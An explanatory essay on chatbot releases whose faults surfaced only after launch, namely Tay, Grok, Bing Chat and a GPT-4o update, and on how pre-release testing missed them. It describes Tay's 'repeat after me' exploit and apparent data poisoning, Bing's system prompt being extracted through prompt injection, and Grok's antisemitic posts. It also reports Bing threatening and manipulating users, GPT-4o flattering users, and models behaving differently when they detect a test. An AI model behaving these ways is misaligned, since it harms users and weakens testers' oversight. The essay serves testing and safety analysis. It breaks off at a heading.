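# Chatbot Releases That Exposed Behavior Missed in Testing

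## How chatbots are tested before release and how a failure gets through

Companies test their chatbots before release, yet several have learned of a serious fault only from the public, within days or even hours of launch. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in March 2016. According to the company's account, copied in the AI Incident Database, its staff had built filters, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested the program, but hostile users still found a weakness in the first 24 hours. Users with no hostile intent have also exposed faults. In February 2023, curious people who kept talking to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, brought out strange behavior. In April 2025, one weekend of ordinary use showed that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, flattered its users.

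All of these products were tested before release, but the tests missed behavior that users found quickly. The explanation depends largely on what was new about the situations users created, and on whether testers could plausibly have created them first. Judging that requires knowing what testers do and why chatbots need this kind of testing.

### What shapes a chatbot's answers

A modern chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. In post-training, the developer refines the model for its intended job, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards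 some kinds of output and penalizes others.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, describes the reinforcement learning step. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer rates each one with a set of reward signals. These are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. The developer then updates the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

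How a developer weights the training signals matters as much as which signals it chooses. Suppose a developer uses only two, correctness and user approval, and the model writes two answers to the same question. One answer is blunt and right, and scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval. The other is warm and vague, and scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80 percent of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.58. If correctness counts for 40 percent, the warm answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64, and training pushes the model toward warm, vague answers, including in conversations nobody considered when choosing the percentages. Real training combines more signals in more complicated ways, so the outcome is harder to foresee.

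To find out how a new model behaves, a developer has to send it messages and read the replies, which can differ even when the message is the same. Engineers do not write the model's behavior down as rules. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI attributes a verbal habit that spread through several of its models to one of the "many small incentives" that shape a model's behavior. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so they cannot reliably work out the behavior by inspecting the weights either.

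After training, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. These can be very specific. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool included an instruction never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were plainly relevant to the request. The developer may also add filters, web access and a memory of earlier conversations. The public uses the combined system, so testing the model alone, or with an older system prompt, means testing a slightly different product.

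### The stages of testing

Pre-deployment testing is everything a developer does to check a model's behavior before the public can use it. OpenAI's May 2025 description of its own process is a good example because it covers every step, including those that had just failed.

Testing begins with offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, without real users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Such tests are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing versions of a model, but their scores are only as informative as the prompts and the scoring rule. For instance, many published tests use multiple-choice questions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model can reach the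 right choice by a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability.

OpenAI's staff next run spot checks, which they call "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk at length with the new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They can notice faults that nobody had thought to score. But there are few of these designers, they are not typical users, and their impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

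A bad result on one of OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. These evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, but they also covered the model's answers in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release. For its most capable models, the company also checked whether a release could contribute to severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

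In red teaming, another of these checks, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. OpenAI used internal and external red teams for frontier models and for risky new product features, which suggests that a routine update to an existing model could be released without red teaming. The main advantage of a red team over a fixed list of prompts is that it can follow up a suspicious answer. However, results vary a good deal, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that they depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. A red team that finds no faults therefore hasn't shown that the risk is low.

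The last stage is the A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Whether this counts as pre-deployment testing depends on the definition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classes A/B tests as online testing, which takes place after deployment on live traffic. Unlike in earlier stages, the messages come from people using the chatbot for their own purposes. But the developer sees mainly totals, which show whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

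*How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, describes several newer practices alongside fixed evaluations: monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation (having an unreleased model write the next reply in real past conversations), and adversarial auditing. Every check, old or new, needs messages and a way to judge the answers, and it protects the public only if someone will act on a bad result.

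### Five ways a failure gets through

A missed behavior is something a released chatbot does that pre-release testing did not keep from the public, and that its developer regards as a fault on seeing it in public use. Faults that the developer measured, disclosed and judged tolerable do not count, such as the factual errors that developers know all chatbots sometimes make. A fault that a tester reported but a manager let through does count, because the developer had not understood what the report meant. In many cases the model already had the fault when it was tested, and users exposed it by having different conversations with it than the testers had.

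Some faults are too rare to appear in the test sample. If a pharmacy's chatbot misstates a dose once in every 100,000 answers, it will probably look flawless to a team that reads 2,000 of them. The testers are sending the right kind of message, so a larger sample would help, but it may have to be very large. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million, and a popular chatbot quickly reaches 10 million.

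Other faults are common, but only among users, uses or conversation lengths that the tests didn't cover. For example, a homework helper that its makers tested in sessions of ten messages may start to contradict itself in the sessions of two hundred messages that students hold the night before an exam. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and the inputs it receives in use. "Distribution" means the whole mix of inputs, including the share of each kind. Researchers also use the term for a difference between training and use, but here it refers to the difference between testing and use.

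Running more tests of the same kind can't reveal a failure that occurs only in situations the tests leave out. If the homework helper fails in one of every five very long sessions, but none of the test sessions is long, the expected number of these failures in testing is zero, whether the team runs a thousand sessions or a million. A team that mistakes a missing situation for a rare fault will spend its money on more of the same tests and grow more confident from the clean results without learning anything about the missing situation.

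Test inputs differ from real ones for several reasons. Williams and colleagues observe that developers often write prompts by hand or choose them because they are likely to cause trouble, which makes the test set narrower than real use and deliberately skewed. Even a small difference in wording can matter; in research that Bengio and colleagues cite, putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. Real use also changes over time. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior. That is surely right, but it does not excuse every omission, because developers can easily predict that some conversations will be long and some users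 will be unhappy.

Tests also differ from real use in that a model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, using long tasks that the models carried out on a user's behalf. All six did worse in the tests. The results changed significantly when the purpose of the evaluation was stated, but not when the models were told only that an evaluation was under way. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. A test score can therefore be too low or too high, and it is hard to predict which.

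A fault may also appear during testing, perhaps often, without any test measuring it. A travel assistant may praise every itinerary, including one with a ten-minute connection between two airports, while the scoring program checks only the ticket prices. Williams and colleagues call this an auditing problem and separate it from the problem of sample size. The developer already has conversations that contain the fault and needs a method sensitive enough to find it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

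A fourth possibility is that the system changes after testing. A shop might test its assistant for a month, then add a line to the system prompt on the morning of the launch asking for more humor, which causes the assistant to joke about customers' complaints. Such changes are routine because editing a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and only afterwards restored the older model. How much these edits matter in general is uncertain. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and its successor, although the largest jumps came with new models. System-prompt updates and other adjustments happened in the same periods, and the analysis could not separate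 their effect from that of changes in what users asked.

Finally, someone may notice the fault and be overruled. For example, a tester might report that a tutoring program seems to talk down to weaker pupils, and the product manager might launch it anyway because the trial classes rated it highly. Better detection would not have helped these pupils, because the failure was in the manager's decision. Managers tend to choose to launch when they weigh a few people's unease against good figures and a launch date.

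A single incident can combine several of these failures. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, no test in OpenAI's launch process specifically measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its A/B results were good. Without a measurement of sycophancy, the testers had only their impression to support their concern.

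An investigator with full access to a developer's records could usually work out how the behavior got through testing. If the behavior appears in the old test transcripts, either nobody measured it or somebody discounted it. If it doesn't appear, the investigator can run the old tests many more times. A rare fault will eventually show up, but one that depends on a situation the tests left out will stay hidden until somebody changes the test conversations. Repeating the tests with the system prompt and filters used at launch would show whether a late change caused the failure. Outsiders can seldom do any of this because, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers do not disclose much of what they learn from internal evaluations. The public explanation of a failure therefore rests largely on what users recorded and what the company chose to say afterwards.

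## Public posts as input: Tay in 2016 and Grok in 2025

A chatbot that replies on a social network gets part of its input from anyone who posts there. Users can see which messages work, copy them and try variations within minutes, and thousands of people can do this at once. Two such chatbots posted racist and antisemitic material: Microsoft's Tay in March 2016 and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. Tay failed on its first day in public, while Grok, which had been available since November 2023, failed after an update changed how it handled posts on X (formerly Twitter).

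### Tay's release and shutdown

Tay used the same technology as XiaoIce, an earlier and successful Microsoft chatbot. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in 2014 and that millions of people exchanged messages with it, often when they were lonely or had lost a job. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) explains that XiaoIce stored conversations people had already had online, searched them for similar situations and ranked the possible answers. XiaoIce's developers estimated that these stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations.

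Published figures for XiaoIce's audience in 2016 range from 15 million to 40 million people. Even the lowest figure is far more people than any test could involve, so Microsoft had strong evidence that the technology could keep a friendly conversation going. It had weaker evidence about hostile users. Neff and Nagy note that Chinese social networks are less public than Twitter, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) adds that speech there is more restricted. Microsoft knew the setting was different and presented Tay as a way to find out whether such a chatbot would appeal to people in another culture.

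The fullest account of how Microsoft prepared Tay for release is *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology by Peter Lee, who headed the company's research division. Lee listed filters, user studies and stress tests, and said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience". A tester with that goal would ask for jokes and check whether the conversation flows, whereas a red team would try to embarrass the company. But Lee also said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, so at least some of the work must have assumed that users would have bad intentions. He gave no figures or examples, so it is impossible to judge how thorough the work was.

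Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company designed it to sound like a flippant teenage girl. Tay could tell jokes, play games, share horoscopes and comment on photographs users sent. It posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, roughly 100 a minute.

Within a few hours, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to a magazine article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, shared screenshots and told one another how to make Tay repeat offensive statements. Tay then praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets before taking the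 account offline.

Lee apologized on March 25 and promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay on Twitter again on March 30 while testing it. Tay posted about drugs, and the company quickly shut it down a second time.

### Repeated text and composed replies

Tay's offensive tweets came about in at least two ways. The simpler was a command. Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason that if a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would return any words the user supplied. Tay didn't have to interpret the words or choose an answer, and it posted them from a Microsoft account.

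Fortune (2016) pointed out that SmarterChild, a popular chatbot from around the turn of the century, also repeated users' statements to keep them engaged. But it is unclear whether Microsoft deliberately gave Tay this ability. Davi Ottenheimer found tweets of users exploiting the repeat command, and Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, later found more evidence on 4chan. Thomas, who described his search on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), called the episode a failure of software quality control. In posts quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he argued that the command came from an old rule Microsoft had failed to remove. He believed that Tay used ALICE, a free library of conversation rules, or something like it. Each rule pairs a pattern in the user's message with a form of reply. Microsoft has never published the mechanism, so his explanation is still an informed guess.

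In other cases, Tay composed the offensive reply itself. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay's answer falsely connected both Gervais and atheism with Hitler, although the question mentioned neither Hitler nor politics. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes a launch-day exchange in which a reporter teased Tay about its failure to choose between two pop singers, and it replied with a crude remark about rape. Neff and Nagy say users also exploited Tay's ability to comment on pictures to draw out inappropriate remarks about Hitler.

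Removing the repeat command would therefore have prevented only part of the damage. The Post, citing Business Insider, attributed many of the worst tweets to the command, but nobody has published a count of them. A screenshot of an offensive tweet does not show whether Tay was repeating a user or composing its own text unless it includes the message before it.

### Whether Tay learned during the day

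Many accounts of Tay say that users taught it to be racist. If so, a fresh copy in Microsoft's laboratory would not yet have had the fault. To find it, testers would have had to send Tay hostile messages for hours and then see how it treated a friendly stranger. If Tay did not learn during the day, the fault was there from the beginning, and a single well-chosen message could have exposed it.

Microsoft advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its language to each of them. These statements fit several designs. Tay may have kept a few facts about each user, or added users' phrases to a shared stock of possible answers. Or Microsoft may have planned to collect conversations for weeks and retrain the program later. Only a shared stock of answers, or very rapid retraining,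 would have allowed one group of users to change what everyone else received that afternoon.

The strongest published claim that Tay learned from its users comes from a catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems that Microsoft compiled with the research organization MITRE and others. According to the Tay entry, copied in *Case Studies Page*, the program used its Twitter conversations as training data, and users coordinated to poison that data. A later version, copied in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that people did this with the repeat command and that Tay then used the same language unprompted with innocent users. Microsoft's involvement gives the claim some weight, especially since Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that the company drew on its experience with Tay. However, the original entry cites only Lee's apology and a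 magazine article, and Lee did not describe any training process.

Other writers doubted that Tay learned in any meaningful sense. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) described a system that recorded, sliced and reassembled strings of words, and questioned whether that was "learning". The dispute is partly about vocabulary, because a program that reassembles one user's words in a reply to another can spread abuse whatever the process is called.

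Tay's recorded behavior doesn't settle the matter either. The crude reply to the reporter came on the first day, after very mild provocation, which could mean that hostile users had already influenced the program or that the offensive material was in its original training data. The Post found two tweets in which Tay expressed opposite opinions of the same celebrity, so its output wasn't shifting steadily in one direction. Some of the changes that day probably came from Microsoft. Tay's replies at first seemed to favor Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, but later its answers to every question about the campaign were disapproving and nearly identical, which the Post took as a sign that the staff had intervened.

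Time-stamped logs could show whether Tay learned from its users. If it did, phrases that hostile users typed in the morning should appear in its replies to other users in the afternoon, and the share of offensive replies among those that it composed itself should rise over the day. Microsoft has not released such logs. Tay could clearly reuse text that people had just sent it, but it is unclear whether the program itself changed during those 16 hours.

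### How users saw Tay

Neff and Nagy studied the public's reactions to Tay using 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on its actions or personality between March 23 and April 6, 2016. Both read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their impressions to find anything either had overlooked.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim, a naive program corrupted by Twitter, young people or humanity in general. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. The first group blamed people and the second blamed technology, and Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfactory. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behavior that arises from a program and its users together and depends partly on what the users imagine the program to be. Their best evidence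 was that functionally similar code had been a popular companion in China.

The study is limited as evidence about testing because it sampled only people who chose to comment under a Tay hashtag, and Neff and Nagy did not report how common each reaction was. They also made clear that they were not trying to explain how Tay became antisocial. But their point about imagination is useful for testing, because a user study that begins by telling participants what the chatbot is for will tend to miss uses that follow from a different idea of it. Microsoft offered Tay as entertainment, while many Twitter users treated it as a mirror of society and others as something to break.

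Their review of earlier research is also relevant to how much Microsoft could have expected. A study from 2001, 15 years before Tay, had found that people who talked to computer characters tended to dominate them, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. In a later study, people often swore at chatbots. The hostility in these studies did not come from an organized campaign.

### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the attack

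People who made Twitter bots as a hobby or an art were among Microsoft's harshest critics. Two days after Tay's launch, the journalist Sarah Jeong published interviews with several of them in Motherboard. In extracts reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), Rob Dubbin described maintaining a bot named Olivia Taters. It replied only to people who followed it and had therefore agreed to hear from a bot. Dubbin kept adjusting its filter for offensive language because it kept producing combinations of words that got past the filter. He also deleted bad tweets by hand. He was astonished by how much Tay posted, since he thought no one could supervise an account that posted so quickly.

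Other bot makers expected mistakes and tried to limit the harm. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes Darius Kazemi from the same article. Kazemi made his bots seem as alien as possible, on the theory that a vile remark hurts less when it doesn't seem to come from a person. Microsoft instead gave Tay a human personality. Allison Parrish, another bot maker, objected to the way Tay approached people. In a comment that Exolymph preserves, Parrish said that before the worst tweets appeared, Tay sent an uninvited reply after Parrish quoted a tweet that mentioned it. Parrish thought the reply broke Twitter's rules for automated accounts, and blocked Tay.

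The most common suggestion was a blocklist, a list of words the program may not use. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, said Microsoft could easily have created one or narrowed the range of Tay's replies. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported that chatbot makers usually took this precaution and that Tay apparently lacked it. That seems to conflict with Lee's statement about filtering. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft filtered by subject. New America notes that Tay had prepared answers for some sensitive topics, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a police officer had put in a chokehold. Such filters would have helped little if text from the repeat command bypassed them.

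Users had manipulated earlier bots in much the same way. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, which reprints a Washington Post article, describes Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not?, in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program reused phrases from players. After the game became popular on Reddit, a handful of people filled it with racist messages. Garvan found out when he greeted the bot and it answered with a slur. He removed the slurs and changed the game to tease anyone who tried to put them back.

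In 2015, Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. A staff member at the website Gawker realized that no one was checking the tweets first, and got the company's account to publish a well-known white supremacist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that fed the campaign passages from Hitler's autobiography, and Coca-Cola republished several of them before ending the campaign. The incident closely resembles what happened with Tay a year later, when, according to Neff and Nagy, a user got Tay to repeat the same slogan.

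Microsoft's defenders had reasonable arguments too. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran his own bot, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could make most reply bots produce inflammatory tweets and that the owners could not control it. Dubbin's trouble with his filter supports him. Word lists also miss offensive statements and block harmless ones. When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that it was made up, in words that no list of slurs would catch. And a list that blocks the first few letters of an ethnic slur can prevent a bot from naming Pakistan. MIT Technology Review judged that the usual fixes would not solve the main problem, because Tay did not understand what it was saying.

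The attack also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. Most critics wrote after seeing the tweets, and Microsoft had to prepare for many abuses, some of which it may have stopped without anyone noticing. Lee argued that no company can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. That is a fair defense of the replies Tay composed, whose variety was hard to anticipate, but a poor one of the repeat command, because automatic repetition had publicly embarrassed Coca-Cola on Twitter a year earlier.

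If ten testers had spent an afternoon trying to provoke Tay, each sending one message a minute for four hours, they would have sent 2,400 messages and almost certainly found the repeat command. "Repeat after me" is an obvious thing to say to a chatbot, and the command seems to have worked on nearly anything. Questions about genocide, race and well-known women would probably also have led Tay to write some offensive replies of its own.

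The same testers could easily have missed offensive replies to harmless messages. If Tay gave one such reply in every 5,000, they would have had only about a 38 percent chance of seeing any, while 96,000 tweets would contain about 19. They also would have learned little in an afternoon about how a full day of abuse affects a program that reuses its users' words. Finding the repeat command would have taken away the attackers' easiest method and alerted Microsoft to a gap in its filters, though it would not have made Tay safe.

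### Grok in July 2025

Grok runs on a modern language model, which composes answers far more flexibly than Tay could. When someone mentions @grok in a post on X, Grok replies publicly. The reply depends on the model, xAI's instructions and the posts that xAI's software passes along with the request.

xAI changed the instructions twice within a few days that July. Over the holiday weekend of July 4, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The new version also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a second update went live, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic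 Rants That Praised Hitler* traces to software that processes requests before they reach the model.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, gave itself a nickname based on his name and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some of the requests it was answering were ordinary. When one user asked it to identify a person in a screenshot, Grok gave a name and added a hateful accusation. That evening, xAI stopped the account from posting. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, people could still talk to Grok privately.

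xAI explained itself at the end of the week. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed "deprecated code", meaning old code that the company no longer intended to use. The code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company said that the cause had nothing to do with the underlying language model, and that it had since removed the code.

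The old code had added instructions to the ones Grok normally read. To find out which of them mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behavior stops. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that the company identified:

- The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in the reply.
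- The third told it to answer "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

An engineer who read these lines quickly might have approved them all, since none is an instruction to be antisemitic. The trouble came from combining them with the posts. If a user mentions Grok beneath a string of hateful messages, the software passes those messages to the model, and the second line is an instruction to match their tone. The first line removes a reason for holding back, and the third discourages a dull refusal. Under a thread about gardening, the same three lines would produce a chatty remark on the topic, so a test with ordinary posts could have given good results every time.

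Users' posts affected Grok as part of the input for a particular reply and did not change the model's weights, whereas people thought Tay had learned from its users. A tester could therefore have reproduced the effect on Grok with just one hateful thread and one request.

xAI's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The July 4 change encouraged the same kind of answer as the first of the three lines, and it was already in force when the second update arrived. Musk also wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and had failed because of "garbage" in the underlying model. That is hard to square with the company's claim that the model was not involved. To separate the possible causes, xAI could run the threads from July 8 again with the July 4 instructions in place and the three lines removed. Its ablations may have included this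 test, but it published no figures.

It is also unclear what testing the update had received. Published accounts of xAI's statement describe an investigation after the event but mention no test beforehand. In July 2025, a group of American legislators asked the company whether it had followed its usual evaluation process before the July 4 update, and whether that process had given any warning (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the company said an "unintended action" had given Grok the extra instructions, so xAI may not have arranged to test them.

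### Changes made after testing

Changes to Grok's instructions had also caused public failures before July. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Early on May 14, someone altered the prompt again to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in answer to unrelated questions. One of these questions was about the players on the New York Knicks basketball team, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

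xAI said that whoever made the May change had got around its review process. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, and to add checks on what its employees could edit. It also planned a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Less than two months later, the July instructions arrived through old code that nobody had meant to activate. Publishing a prompt and reviewing edits to it are useful precautions, but they cover only the text in that file. The model reads everything the software sends, whichever part of the software it comes from.

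Software engineers usually guard against this problem with regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change to make sure nothing has broken. For a chatbot like Grok, a program would assemble the input exactly as the model will receive it in use, including instructions from every source. It would then test the model on a fixed set of threads, some friendly and some hateful, and block the update if the answers got worse. This needs to happen automatically, because people who don't know they have changed something won't ask for a test.

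xAI's ablations suggest that such a test could have worked in July. The company's engineers removed and restored lines of text and observed the difference, which means that they could produce the behavior on demand. They did have the advantage of knowing which posts had caused trouble. But by 2025, nobody testing a chatbot for X needed much imagination to include a thread full of extremist posts, and one with the tone-matching instruction in place would have had a good chance of revealing the problem.

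Tay and Grok both took material from a public that could coordinate. In Tay's case, organized users searched for a weakness and taught one another to exploit it. Grok's update made it vulnerable to whatever people had already posted on X, so no campaign was necessary. Microsoft's tests before Tay's launch left out a simple form of abuse. At xAI, even a perfect test in June would have been out of date by July 8, because Grok had new instructions by then. Tay's accidental return on March 30 resembles Grok's failure more than Tay's original launch does, since in both cases a company accidentally released something to the public.

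Grok's next problem came from text written about its earlier failure. On July 9, xAI replaced the model behind the chatbot with a new one, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and sometimes answered this harmless question with the Hitler nickname from the week before, which had become a popular joke. xAI acknowledged the problem on July 15, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, and adjusted the prompts. Testers could not have found those search results before July 8, but they could have planted an insulting web page about Grok among the results and checked whether the model would accept it as a description of itself.

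## Long conversations and unplanned uses: Bing Chat in 2023

Two years before Grok found negative coverage of itself on the web, Microsoft's Bing Chat looked up articles about its own misbehavior and answered questions about them with insults and threats. Users talked to Bing Chat individually and in private, not as part of an organized campaign like the one against Tay. Some of its strangest replies came when people talked to it for longer, or asked more personal questions, than Microsoft had expected.

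### The first ten days

Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Its chat feature, built on an OpenAI language model, answered questions with links to sources and let people ask follow-ups. Microsoft restricted access to people on a waiting list, but O'Donnell's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* reports that the preview covered more than 169 countries.

Microsoft had called the chatbot Sydney during development, and the system prompt used that name while instructing the chatbot never to reveal it. The name stayed secret for about a day. Fortune (2023) reported on February 8 that Bing had mentioned a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, without any prompting, in a conversation with the Associated Press about language models. That same day, a Twitter user named Kevin Liu announced that he had extracted the whole system prompt, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)*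 on Kris Yotam's wiki. Liu used prompt injection, in which a message gets the model to ignore its instructions. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same on February 9, and Microsoft later confirmed that Liu's text was genuine.

The following week, Bing gave the replies that made it notorious. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film was due in December 2022 and not out yet, and insisted that the year was 2022. When the user disagreed, it suggested that the user's phone had a virus, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and demanded an apology. Willison (2023) collected this conversation and several like it in *Bing*.

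Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, asked Bing about coverage of its factual mistakes. His article *Is Bing too belligerent?* reports that Bing denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. Bing then compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the best-known conversation, which took place on the evening of February 14 and lasted two hours. Roose brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide, and asked Bing about its own. Bing wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it wrote that it was really Sydney and that it loved him. It told him that he didn't love his spouse, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about movies and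 programming. The New York Times published the column and the transcript on February 16.

By then Microsoft had already offered a first explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. The post reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but it also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". An approval figure like this can easily hide such a fault, because most people were using Bing for short searches. On February 17, the company limited the length of conversations.

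### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company prepared for the release. In late summer 2022, its staff began examining GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing, without any added safeguards. Working with OpenAI, they tried to get the model to produce harmful responses and looked for ways to misuse it. A team of experts from several disciplines then ran "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing itself before the preview opened. Other testers looked for weaknesses in the new features without trying to break anything.

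That account is more detailed than the one Microsoft gave for Tay, but it omits how many people took part and how long their conversations lasted. It also dates from April 2023, two months after the launch, and it isn't always clear when the company adopted each method. One method uses a program that plays the user in simulated conversations. Microsoft presents this as part of an updated process, so it may have added the program only after the trouble in February.

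The account gives more detail about what Microsoft was looking for. Microsoft developed measures for jailbreaks (messages that get a model past its safeguards), harmful content, and statements that Bing's sources did not support. According to Microsoft, red teaming Bing helped it understand how "adversarial actors" could exploit the system. A chatbot telling a married man that he doesn't love his spouse fits badly into these categories. A tester might have seen the beginning of such a conversation and found it odd without having a category to record it under.

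Three times in Roose's transcript, Bing began to describe destructive acts or how it might carry them out, and a safety filter replaced the reply with a stock refusal. The filter didn't remove any of Bing's declarations of love. Microsoft had evidently anticipated talk of hacking and viruses, but the filter didn't catch all of it. When Roose asked again and called the question hypothetical, Bing listed hacking into websites and spreading malware, and that reply stayed up.

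Microsoft also says it learned "during the preview period" that very long sessions could produce repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone responses, a problem it calls conversational drift. It does not say that its testers had established this before February 7, though it would have had good reason to say so if they had.

### How one reply affects the next

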